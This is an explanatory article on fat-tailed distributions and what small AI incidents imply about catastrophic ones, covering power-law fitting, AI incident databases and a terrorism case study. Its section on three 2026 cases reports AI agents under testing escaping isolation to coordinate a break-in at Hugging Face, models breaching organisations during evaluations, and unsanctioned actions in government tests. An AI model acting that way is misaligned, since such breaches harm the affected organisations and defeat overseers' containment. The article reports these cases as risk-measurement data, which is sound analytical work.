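# Fat-tailed distributions and the inference from small AI-driven shocks to catastrophe

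## What fat tails are and why a calm record can mislead

A fat-tailed distribution is one in which very large values are rare but frequent enough to make up much of the total. The sizes of wars and the populations of cities are standard examples because most are small and a few are enormous. In a thin-tailed distribution, like that of human height, values far from the average almost never occur. The difference matters to anyone using a record of modest events to judge how bad a later one could be.

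People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have this problem, because the harms on record are limited and the harms that worry them most have no precedent. An AI-driven shock, as the term is used here, is a harmful event that an AI system causes, by what it does or by failing. The question is what a run of small shocks implies about a catastrophic one. *Long-Tailed and Thin-Tailed Distributions*, an appendix to an AI safety textbook, presents rare extreme events as important for identifying and managing AI risk. Most of the mathematics is older and comes from work on subjects such as earthquakes, wars and finance.

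### Sizes, tails and one comparison

Describing a tail requires a size for each event, such as deaths or dollars lost. Some sizes cluster around a typical value, as human heights do. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, notes that the tallest man on record stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. American towns and cities range from 52 people in Duffield, Virginia, to 8 million in New York, a ratio of at least 150,000. An average describes heights well but town populations badly. The mean American settlement had 8,226 inhabitants in 2000, and New York had nearly a thousand times as many. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, call this mean useless for most purposes because a significant part of the population lives in far larger cities.

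The survival function gives, for each size x, the probability that an event is larger than x, written P(X exceeds x). It falls as x rises, and its far end, which holds the largest and rarest values, is the tail. Under an exponential distribution, adding a fixed amount to x always divides the probability by the same factor. Under a power law, multiplying x by a fixed factor does so:

P(X exceeds x) = (x / threshold)^(-a)

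The threshold is the size above which the formula holds. Clauset and colleagues point out that few real quantities follow a power law at every size, so in practice the claim that a quantity follows one applies only to its tail. The number a is the tail exponent. A tenfold rise in size divides the probability by 10^a, so a smaller a means a fatter tail.

A distribution is thin-tailed if its tail falls at least as fast as an exponential, as the normal distribution's does, and fat-tailed if its tail falls roughly as a power law. The lognormal, the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is normal, lies between the two. It can look like a power law over a limited range, but its far tail falls faster. Authors use these labels differently. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) uses "thick" for tails much heavier than the normal's, keeps "fat" for the extreme cases, and avoids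 "heavy" and "long".

In two imaginary records of harm, 1 event in 100 exceeds size 10. One record is exponential, and its survival probability falls tenfold with every 5 units of size. The other is a power law with a = 2 and a threshold of 1. Their usual summary statistics are similar, with a median event of 1.5 under the exponential and 1.4 under the power law, and means of 2.2 and 2.0. But events much larger than 10 are far more likely under the power law.

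| Size x | P(X exceeds x), exponential | P(X exceeds x), power law with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 |
| 20 | 10^-4 | 2.5 × 10^-3 |
| 50 | 10^-10 | 4 × 10^-4 |
| 100 | 10^-20 | 10^-4 |

At a thousand events a year, the power law produces an event above 100 about once a decade. The exponential produces one about every 10^17 years, which is several million times the age of the universe. Under the exponential, events above 10 average about 12 and events above 100 average about 102. Under the power law, they average about 20 and 200, and the average stays at twice the threshold however high the threshold is. Newman proves that the power law is the only distribution that keeps the same shape at every scale.

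Fat tails also change how large totals arise. If two events are drawn from the power law above, the chance that at least one exceeds 200 is about 1 in 20,000, while the chance that both exceed 100 is 1 in 100 million. A pair with a very large total therefore nearly always contains one very large event and one ordinary one. Taleb draws his main boundary between kinds of distribution at the point where the largest event accounts for nearly all of a large sum. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) uses the same boundary to identify the cases where tail events dominate the impact.

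### Published exponents and infinite averages

Published exponents follow two conventions. Taleb quotes the exponent of the survival function, which is a. Newman quotes the exponent of the density, as do Clauset and colleagues. The density describes how common sizes close to x are. Adding it up from x outwards gives the survival function and lowers the exponent by one, so the density exponent is a + 1. If a published density exponent is 2.5, then a is 1.5, and a reader who uses 2.5 as a will understate the chance of an event ten times larger by a factor of ten.

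The conversion matters most near a = 1 and a = 2, because the mean of a power law is finite only if a exceeds 1, and the variance only if a exceeds 2. The mean depends on the area under the survival function above the threshold, and for a power law that area is infinite unless a exceeds 1. If a exceeds 1, the mean is a/(a − 1) times the threshold. The variance depends on squared sizes, which grow faster, so it needs a steeper tail to be finite. Newman's converted estimates include values on both sides of these limits.

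| Quantity | Density exponent (Newman) | Tail exponent a | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of wars, 1816–1980 | 1.80 | 0.80 | infinite | infinite |
| Intensity of solar flares | 1.83 | 0.83 | infinite | infinite |
| Populations of US cities | 2.30 | 1.30 | finite | infinite |
| Amplitude of Californian earthquakes | 3.04 | 2.04 | finite | finite |

These entries are uncertain. The estimated exponent for earthquakes implies a finite variance, but it is only one standard error (0.04) from the range where the variance is infinite. The exponent for wars implies an infinite mean, but it is about two standard errors (0.09 each) from the range where the mean is finite. Newman adds that these standard errors don't account for mistakes in choosing the threshold or in assuming a power law at all.

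Any list of real events has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the distribution's mean is infinite, this average never settles as the list grows. The largest of n events grows roughly as n to the power 1/a, because it falls near the size at which the survival function drops to 1/n. With a = 0.8, a record with ten times as many events has a largest event about 18 times as big. The total therefore grows faster than the number of events, and the average keeps climbing in jumps.

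If a is only just above 1, the mean is finite, but the average of a short record tends to fall below it. With a = 1.1 and a threshold of 1, the true mean is 11, and the top 1 percent of events account for about two thirds of it. A record of 100 events will contain about one event from that top 1 percent, usually one of the smaller ones, so its average will usually be well below 11.

Real harm has a ceiling. No pandemic can kill more people than are alive, so the mean number of deaths cannot be infinite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, treat such cases as quantities with an extremely wide but limited range, which an analyst who looks only at the data could mistake for ones with an infinite mean. They made the same argument about epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). In practice, an "infinite" mean is one that depends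 heavily on where the ceiling lies, and the record may contain no information about that.

Newman's data on wars show how heavily the average depends on the largest war assumed possible. He measures intensity in battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries at war, with a threshold of 3. The worst war in the data, between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s, reached 382. If the fitted power law is cut off there, the average war above the threshold kills about 20 per 10,000. The average rises to about 27 with a ceiling of 1,000, and to about 49 with a ceiling of 10,000, where everyone dies. It also depends on the shape of the tail near the ceiling. *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020) objects that Cirillo and Taleb's choice of shape is one of infinitely many, each with its own mean.

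### Where power laws come from

Several different processes generate power laws. One is exponential growth that stops at a random time. If something grows at rate b and has a constant chance s of stopping per unit of time, its final size follows a power law with a = s/b, so the tail is fatter when growth is fast and stopping is unlikely. Another is the cascade. In the forest-fire model that Newman describes, trees sprout at random on a grid, and lightning burns the tree it strikes and every tree connected to it. A sparse forest has only small fires. At a critical density, where about 59 percent of the squares hold a tree, connected clusters of every size appear. Few systems would sit exactly at such a point by chance, but in some models growth and burning drive the forest towards it without outside tuning.

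AI systems could plausibly copy errors to one another in a similar cascade, but it would take data to show that the sizes of AI incidents follow a power law. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that claims of power laws keep multiplying, while researchers have recently questioned how common they are. Newman lists broad distributions that don't fit a power law, at least not over their whole range: counts of North American birds look lognormal, and the sizes of American wildfires, which span six orders of magnitude, may follow a power law only up to a cutoff. Clauset and colleagues hold that the most one can usually say is that observations are consistent with a power law. Without a proper fit, a wide spread of incident sizes does not show that they follow a power law.

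### What small events imply, and what silence implies

If the tail is fat, and if large events come from the same process as small ones, then a long list of small events implies large ones that nobody has seen yet. In the imaginary power-law record, on average one in every 10,000 events above size 1 is also above 100. The argument depends on both conditions. Falls from ladders, Taleb's example of a thin-tailed harm, happen constantly, but they don't make a fall that kills a million people more likely. Epidemics can kill as few people as ladder falls do in an ordinary year and then kill far more in another.

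The same arithmetic makes the absence of large events weak evidence of safety. Suppose an analyst gives even odds to the exponential and the power law, and then sees 1,000 events with none above 100. That outcome is nearly certain under the exponential and has a probability of 90 percent under the power law, so the odds move only from 50–50 to about 52–48. Events of middling size are more informative, since the expected number above 20 is two or three under the power law and 0.1 under the exponential. A single event above 100 would settle the question, because it is about 10^16 times likelier under the power law. Taleb makes the same point about choosing between a normal distribution and a power law, where one sufficiently extreme observation is enough to indicate the power law.

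In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) observes that most people treat the small hazards they have lived through as an upper bound, rather than extrapolating from them to the possibility of large ones. He cites evidence from floods. Kates (1962) found that the worst recent flood appeared to set the largest loss that managers on flood plains thought worth their concern, and people turn down flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. Burton and colleagues (1978) reported that dams and levees make floods less frequent but also lead people to take fewer precautions, so each remaining flood does far more damage and the average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky adds that people may also underrate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened.

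Any safety programme could be misled in the way the dam example describes, although floods are quite different from AI and he words the generalisation cautiously ("It seems that"). A safeguard that stops minor incidents but leaves major ones possible will produce a calm record, which is very little evidence about the risk of major incidents.

### Three quantities that need separate evidence

In AI, this reasoning applies to three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is the harm done by AI incidents, measured in deaths or money. These incidents follow no schedule, some go unreported, and the systems involved change from year to year.

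Another example is the risk score of a model's inputs. An evaluator gives one model many inputs and scores each by how prone the model is to answer it harmfully. The aim is to use a modest-sized test to estimate how bad the worst input will be once the public has sent the model far more. The evaluator can keep the model fixed and collect as many scores as the budget allows, which nobody can do with disasters.

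The remaining quantity is the size of advances in AI capability, or how much each new method or system improves on earlier ones. It does not measure harm. If its distribution had a fat tail, a few large jumps would make up much of all progress. This is relevant to an old dispute over whether AI systems that do AI research could improve very suddenly.

Success with one of these quantities does not carry over to the others. A power law that correctly predicts a model's worst answers does not give the exponent for deaths, because the same harmful answer may lead to no deaths when one person uses it and many when another does. Similarly, a fat tail in incident losses would not be evidence that research moves in jumps. An analyst has to fit a distribution to each quantity's own data and argue separately that its largest values arise in the same way as its small ones.

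## Choosing what counts as an event and how to measure it

To fit a tail to the harm from AI, an analyst needs a list of events and the size of each. No ready-made list exists, so the analyst has to choose a unit of harm, decide when several losses count as one event, set a minimum size, pick the years to cover and decide whether to adjust for the growing use of AI. Each choice can change how fat-tailed the same history looks.

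### The unit of harm

Financial losses need not grow in proportion to the number of victims. If the number of victims follows a power law with tail exponent a, and the loss grows as the number of victims to the power c, then the loss also follows a power law, with exponent a/c. This is because the loss exceeds y only when the number of victims exceeds y^(1/c).

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) fits a power law to cyber events, measuring each by a weighted count of its victims. The density exponent is 1.74, so a is 0.74, which is low enough to make the mean infinite. If the loss grew only as the square root of the number of victims, because very widespread events cost each victim little, a for monetary loss would be 1.48 and the mean would be finite. If the loss grew as the power 1.5, because widespread failures are also harder to repair, a would be 0.49. These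 values of c, 0.5 and 1.5, are made up, and an analyst would have to measure the real one.

A count of people affected can mean people harmed or people exposed to risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* separates the two, with cut-offs at 1,000 and 1 million. A fault in a popular chatbot exposes all its users but may harm very few. If events are measured by exposure, their sizes could therefore have a fat tail simply because a few products have most of the users.

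### One event or many

Suppose a fault in one AI model costs 10,000 firms $100,000 each. An analyst who counts losses by firm records 10,000 modest losses, while one who counts by cause records a single $1 billion loss in the tail of the distribution, even though the total is the same.

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that a single cause will produce many losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how insurers could cover AI agents, which plan and act with little human oversight. They report that three companies provide the underlying models for over 80 percent of deployments, so a defect at one of them could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Anyone who has to pay the total should group losses by cause, even though this leaves fewer events and makes the estimate of the exponent less certain.

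A bad grouping rule can also create a giant event that never happened. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 264,776 news reports of AI incidents into groups about the same event. In early trials, they let a chain of matches join two reports, and more than 260,000 reports ended up in one group. Their final rule adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there, and the largest group has 151 reports. But this stricter rule produced 476 groups on a test set of 351 known incidents, so it must have split some events and made them look smaller.

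### Which events get on the list

Small incidents often go unreported, which makes large ones look more common than they are. If the true tail exponent is a and the chance of a report grows with size as x^r, the reported events have a tail exponent of a − r. With a = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the apparent exponent is 1, which implies an infinite mean even though the true mean is finite. The distortion disappears above the size at which every event is reported, so the threshold for a fit should be at least that high.

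Large losses from AI can also go unrecorded, which makes the tail look thinner than it is. Trout and colleagues note that many lawsuits end in private settlements, and that businesses have reputational reasons to keep quiet about failures. They add that AI agents often fail silently, by producing plausible but wrong results.

Another decision is whether to count near misses. An older severity scale on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, grades an event "severe" if it gravely injured or killed a small number of people, or almost did. Near misses are useful evidence of what could happen, but including them in a record of actual harm puts events that hurt nobody in the tail.

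The choice of years matters most when large events are few. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) covers autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025 and rates 96 percent of them "negligible" or "minor". Only three reach "substantial". One of those happened in December 2017, so a record starting in January 2018 would lose a third of its worst events. That incident involved a wildfire and the navigation app Waze, so a stricter definition of an autonomous vehicle would also exclude it.

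A long window can also mislead if the systems change during it. Suppose harms follow an exponential distribution, with an average of 1 for the first 90 percent of events and 10 for the rest, because later systems do more important work. About 7 events in 10,000 will exceed 50. Under a single exponential distribution with the same overall average, 1.9, only about 4 in a trillion would. An analyst who assumes a stationary process, one whose event rate and size distribution don't change over time, would mistake this mixture of two thin-tailed distributions for a fat-tailed one.

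### What the AI incident records contain

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the commonly cited repositories each define an incident differently. AIAAIC, for example, requires a "sudden" event, which seems to exclude harm that builds up slowly. Counts also depend on whether an entry is a report or an incident. Zhang and colleagues count about 5,000 reports in the AI Incident Database, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* counts 1,600 incidents in the same database.

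The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says it finds events through a service that processes over 150,000 international press articles a day and groups those about the same event. Globaia's *Already Happening*, a catalogue of AI harms, puts the monitor at over 14,000 entries and sets out the OECD's terms. An "incident" involves actual harm, a "serious incident" includes death or serious damage to health, and a "disaster" disrupts a community enough to test its capacity to cope. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. These classes depend on context and have no numerical sizes.

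The volume of news coverage doesn't measure the size of an incident. A chatbot's embarrassing remark can get more coverage than a costly failure inside a company. Zhang and colleagues fit a power law to the number of reports per incident and get an exponent of about 2.53. They don't say which convention they use, so a could be 2.53, with a finite variance, or 1.53, with an infinite one. Either way, the exponent describes press attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise reports patterns in the share of coverage that 14 themes receive.

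The MIT tracker comes closest to measuring harm. It takes incidents from the AI Incident Database and grades them on a scale adapted from one by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Grading by hand had been slow, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports CSET classifications for only 214 incidents. A language model now does the grading, as Mylius describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). The model summarises the reports, lists the harms, and then grades each kind of harm separately, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

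Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents may have a grade one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence is still forthcoming. Such errors matter far more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, found 1,498 incidents in the tracker's June 2026 data. For direct financial harm, 1,166 had grade 1 and only 10 had grade 5. If the model wrongly raised ten incidents from grades 3 and 4 to grade 5, it would double the number counted as catastrophes.

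A more basic problem is that the grades are ordinal, so they rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one grade is than the next. About 1 incident in 150 has grade 5 for direct financial harm. If every incident has at least grade 1, losses follow a power law from there upwards, and each grade starts at a fixed multiple of the loss at which the grade below starts, then the exponent depends almost entirely on that multiple.

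| Each grade starts at | Implied tail exponent a | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the grade below | 1.8 | finite |
| 3 times the grade below | 1.1 | finite |
| 10 times the grade below | 0.5 | infinite |

If each grade instead started a fixed number of dollars above the last, the same two counts would fit an exponential. Exact dollar boundaries would settle this, but the top grade would still contain the whole tail, grouping a loss just above its floor with one a thousand times larger. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which grades the severity of mistakes by 21 language models, has the same limit. It therefore uses "heavy-tailed" only for a distribution that falls more slowly than an exponential across its eight positive grades, and makes no claim about what lies beyond them.

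Giudici and colleagues avoid treating grades as amounts by measuring how unevenly incidents are spread across them. Environmental harm ranks highest of the ten categories on their index, although the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports only one incident graded above negligible for direct environmental damage. Environmental harm scores high because nearly all the incidents share one grade, and Giudici and colleagues warn that high values don't by themselves indicate severe harm.

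As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a tail fit for the harm done by AI incidents. The existing fits are for related quantities: press reports per incident, the graded errors of language models, and the number of victims of cyber events in general.

### Correcting for growing use

Incidents should rise as more people use AI, so a count of them means little without some measure of use. Trout and colleagues wanted a measure like road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series, each scaled to equal 1 in 2023: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures cover banned accounts, moderated content and reports to a child-protection centre. Their usage index averages the number of Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT users, ChatGPT's daily messages, the volume of text that models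 process, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. When Trout and colleagues left out any one series, the ratio for 2025 was still between 11 and 31 percent of its 2023 level. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that omitted one or two series. It rose sharply in the other version, which used only the companies' disclosures, partly because data for 2023 were missing.

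Trout and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can't repair the series. Press interest in AI inflates the database's count, while familiarity with AI failures lowers it, and they suspect that under-reporting has the larger effect. A company that spends more on detection finds more misuse, and its disclosures include attempts that it stopped, so the index mixes actual harm with prevented harm. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win, and there are only three yearly data points. The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT's messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth.

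Trout and colleagues also see "signs of thickening tails", meaning that the worst losses are rising. They start with an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. They then cite a solar company that sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, with tens of millions of dollars in contracts at stake, and wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions. They fit no distribution to these examples, which mix a court-ordered refund, an alleged loss and a guess about future settlements.

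More incidents would tend to raise the worst loss even if the tail stayed the same. If incidents really became 3.8 times as common, the largest in a year would typically be 3.8 times as big with a = 1, and 2.4 times as big with a = 1.5. The examples suggest a much steeper rise, but that depends on the choice to start with a refund. A history that included older kinds of automation would start with more serious harm. Giudici and colleagues, for example, reproduce an entry from 2018 in which the harmed parties are the passengers and crew of an aeroplane, with a grade of 4 for physical harm.

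Dividing the number of incidents by use adjusts their frequency but not their size. An analyst could also divide each loss by the amount of use in its year, much as Newman's figures for wars divide deaths by population. On the usage index, a $19 million loss in 2025 would then count the same as a $1 million loss in 2023. The adjusted tail would no longer describe the sums actually lost, and it would look thinner if the largest losses are recent.

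Trout, the corresponding author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that produced the index. Both findings suit the company, since a falling incident rate makes agents easier to insure and rising losses make insurance more attractive. The report publishes its method and sensitivity tests, so others can check the finding that the incident rate is falling, but there is no comparable test for the finding that losses are rising.

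### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack. According to Globaia's summary of their work, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated and about 700 joined the attack. Separately, Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

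| Measure | OpenAI agents | Anthropic models | AISI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in money | no known figure | no known figure | no known figure |
| Organisations breached | 1 | 3 | not comparable (19 actions) |
| Agents taking part | about 700 | no known figure | no known figure (10 runs) |

The cases cannot be ranked by money. The Anthropic case is the largest by number of organisations breached. Counting breached systems instead might reverse that order, since one organisation can have many, but Globaia gives no such count for Hugging Face. The OpenAI case probably involved by far the most agents, either 700 or 1,200 depending on whether agents that only communicated are included. None of these counts measures harm, since 700 agents could do less damage than one.

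The number of events also depends on the unit chosen. AISI's result is 19 events if each action is an event, 10 if each run is, and 1 if the whole test is. Globaia classes the Hugging Face attack as an incident in the OECD's sense because it compromised real systems. An unsanctioned action that harmed nobody would be at most a hazard, so a list restricted to incidents would omit it.

Correcting for exposure changes the order again, making the OpenAI case the smaller of the two. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8 percent of its runs. The 700 attackers were at most 3.5 percent of the "tens of thousands" of agents that OpenAI launched, if that phrase means at least 20,000. But most of those agents may never have come across the group that planned the attack. Globaia reports that, among agents already in contact with the group when the attack began, participation rose from about a fifth to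 over 90 percent within hours.

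## Fitting a power law to past events and testing the fit

An analyst with a list of events and their sizes can estimate the tail exponent a, then check whether a power law describes the list at all. Records of AI incidents don't yet contain usable sizes. The fullest worked example comes from terrorism, where databases give the number of deaths for thousands of attacks.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

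The traditional method uses a graph. Taking logarithms of the power law's survival function gives

log P(X exceeds x) = −a × log(x / threshold)

On a log-log plot, where equal steps along either axis multiply the value by the same factor, the power law is a straight line with slope −a. Since Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the 19th century, researchers have plotted data this way, drawn the best-fitting line and read the exponent off its slope.

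Data from other distributions can also look straight on a log-log plot. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots were roughly straight. Researchers often report r², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, but a high r² is little evidence for a power law because lognormal data can also produce one.

The slope can also be badly wrong. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a = 1.5 and fitted lines to a histogram of them. They got a = 0.39 when the bars had equal widths and 0.19 when the bars were wider for larger values. Both results imply an infinite mean, although the true mean is three times the threshold. The standard errors, 0.05 and 0.02, were far smaller than the actual errors. A line through the survival function came much closer, at 1.480, but its standard error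 of 0.004 was far too small because the usual formula treats neighbouring points on the curve as independent, when they share most of their events. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also warns that such graphical fits "can be grossly erroneous".

### A procedure in four steps

Clauset and colleagues recommend estimating the exponent without a graph. If sizes follow a power law, the natural logarithm of size divided by threshold has an average of 1/a. The estimate of a is therefore one over the observed average:

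a = n / Σ ln(x_i / threshold)

Here n is the number of events at or above the threshold, and the sum runs over those events. The formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of a that makes the observed sizes most probable. Its standard error is about a/√n. On the 10,000 simulated values, the estimate was 1.50 with a standard error of 0.02.

Whole-number sizes, such as deaths, need a slightly different formula. When Clauset and colleagues applied the formula above to whole numbers with a threshold of 1, they got an exponent of 3.46 instead of the correct 1.5. Subtracting one half from the threshold inside the logarithm removes most of this error if the threshold is about 6 or more.

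The next step is to choose the threshold. A threshold that is too low biases the exponent by including events that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high discards good data. For each possible threshold, Clauset and colleagues fit the exponent a and measure the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted survival functions, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. They keep the threshold with the smallest distance. In a deliberately difficult test, the method needed about 1,000 events above the threshold to work well. They consider it safer to set the threshold slightly too high than too low.

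The formula returns an exponent for any list of sizes, even one that doesn't follow a power law, so the analyst has to test the fit. The test compares the gap between the real data and the fitted power law with the gaps that chance would produce if the power law were true. The analyst generates thousands of artificial lists that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it, then fits each one from scratch and measures its gap. The p-value is the share of artificial lists whose gap is larger than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this share is 10 percent or less.

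The last step is to compare the power law with rival distributions. The analyst calculates how probable the observed sizes are under each distribution and takes the ratio. A second p-value shows whether the ratio is further from 1 than chance would explain, and if it isn't, the comparison is inconclusive. One rival is the lognormal. Another is a power law with a cut-off, which follows a power law up to a certain size and then falls exponentially. The pure power law is a special case of the version with a cut-off and can never fit better, so the analyst has to check whether adding the cut-off improves the fit by more than chance would.

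Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, and 17 passed the test of fit. They found the power law truly convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, and even there the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive. For nine data sets, including forest fires and solar flares, a cut-off clearly improved the fit. For Californian earthquakes, they estimated the exponent *a* at 0.64, down from Newman's earlier 2.04. At 0.64 the mean and variance are infinite, but the pure power law failed the test of fit.

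### Ten events by hand

Suppose a record contains ten harmful events above a threshold of 1, with sizes 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9, 2.3, 3.1, 4.8, 9 and 40. Their natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.336, 0.405, 0.642, 0.833, 1.131, 1.569, 2.197 and 3.689, which add up to 11.08. The estimate of a is 10/11.08, or 0.90, and its standard error is 0.90/√10, or 0.285.

A rough 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.34 to 1.46, so the record is compatible with either an infinite or a finite mean. The chance that a further event exceeds 400, ten times the worst so far, is about 0.4 percent if a = 0.90, 13 percent if a = 0.34, and 0.02 percent if a = 1.46.

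With so few events, the rough interval is inaccurate. An exact calculation gives 0.43 to 1.54, which still includes values above and below 1. The formula also overestimates a in small samples, by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average. With ten events the average overestimate is 11 percent, which makes the tail look thinner than it is.

The result depends heavily on the largest event. Removing it raises a to 1.22, makes the mean finite, and lowers the estimated chance of an event above 400 to 0.07 percent. If its true size were 400 rather than 40, a would be 0.75. Raising the threshold to 2 has a smaller effect, giving a = 0.84, but it leaves only five events and increases the standard error to 0.38.

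The power law fits these events well. The largest gap between the data and the fitted curve is just above 1.5, where 60 percent of the events are larger and the curve predicts 69 percent. Ten draws from a true power law usually produce a bigger gap. An exponential fits much worse, making the ten sizes about 180 times less probable than the power law does. But a lognormal fitted above the same threshold makes them about 1 percent more probable, so these events don't show which of those two is right. The chance of an event above 400 is similar under both, 0.3 percent for the lognormal and 0.4 percent for the power law. Above 40,000, the lognormal's chance is only about a fifth of the power law's.

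### The sizes of terrorist attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006, including 9,101 that killed at least one person. Each entry covered one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appeared as three events, the largest of which killed 2,749 people in New York. They fitted a power law to the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. The exponent was a = 1.38 (standard error 0.06), which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance.

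The fit was good, and Clauset, Young and Gleditsch concluded that large attacks are not outliers and don't need a different explanation from small ones. They also adapted a statistical model of how often countries suffer attacks so that it predicted deaths. Its highest prediction for any attack was below 10.

They reported that they could convincingly reject the lognormal. But when Clauset and colleagues applied their four-step procedure to 9,101 deadly attacks from the same period, the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.78). The power law still passed the test of fit (p = 0.68). The standard error of a rose from 0.06 to 0.2, presumably because it now allowed for uncertainty about the threshold.

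The exponent, a, also depended on which attacks were included. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch fitted successive two-year periods and found that a stayed near 1 for the first 30 years, then moved to about 1.5 after 1998. New managers took over the database that year and began to include many more domestic attacks. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch suspect that large attacks looked too common in the earlier data because most domestic attacks were missing. The move away from 1, the boundary between finite and infinite means, may therefore be the result of a change in recording rules. When they counted deaths and injuries together, a was also lower in industrialised countries (1.02) than elsewhere (1.51).

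### The probability of an attack as deadly as 9/11

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated how likely it was that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more, the death toll in New York on September 11, 2001. Their data included 13,274 deadly attacks, of which 994 killed at least 10 people. The New York attack was nearly six times as deadly as the next largest, a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500.

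They first removed the New York attack so it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. They then drew attacks at random from the remaining list, allowing repeats, to make a new list of the same length. This method, called a bootstrap, shows how much the answer would vary if history had produced a slightly different record. For each new list, they fitted a tail and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 or more people. They averaged the results over 10,000 lists.

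The analysis used three shapes for the tail because the right one was unknown. The third, the stretched exponential, falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than any power law.

| Tail model | Threshold | Probability, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law | 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
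| Power law | estimated for each list | 35% | 18–67% |

Clauset and Woodard summarise these results as 11–35 percent. That range covers only the four central estimates, and the intervals around them run from 6 to 67 percent. Clauset and Woodard treat an event as statistically unlikely if its probability is below about 1 percent, and by that standard the attack was not an outlier under any of the four models. The models give such similar results partly because the extrapolation is short, to less than six times the size of the next largest attack.

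Including the New York attack would barely change the estimates. With the simple formula and a threshold of 10, a falls from 1.40 to about 1.39, and the estimated probability rises from about 32 to 33 percent. In the ten-event example, by contrast, removing the largest event raised a from 0.90 to 1.22. The terrorism estimates change less because the tail contains nearly a thousand events, so no single one has much weight.

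Changing the data or the threshold had a much larger effect. A second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gave 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent. The power law fitted to it failed the test of fit, possibly because many death tolls were round numbers. Fitting a separate tail for each type of weapon gave 56 percent. For attacks in industrialised countries alone, the probability was 3 percent with the automatically chosen threshold and 23 percent when Clauset and Woodard fixed it at 10 deaths. In those countries, the number of attacks falls faster with size below 10 deaths than above, and the automatic threshold was low enough that the many small attacks dominated the fit.

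Setting the threshold too low can make a catastrophe look less likely. With a = 1.4, a power law that starts at one death predicts that 4 percent of deadly attacks kill 10 or more people, but the real share is 7.5 percent. The estimated probability of an attack on the scale of 9/11 is then 18 percent, compared with 32 percent for the same a and a threshold of 10.

### Objections to the estimate

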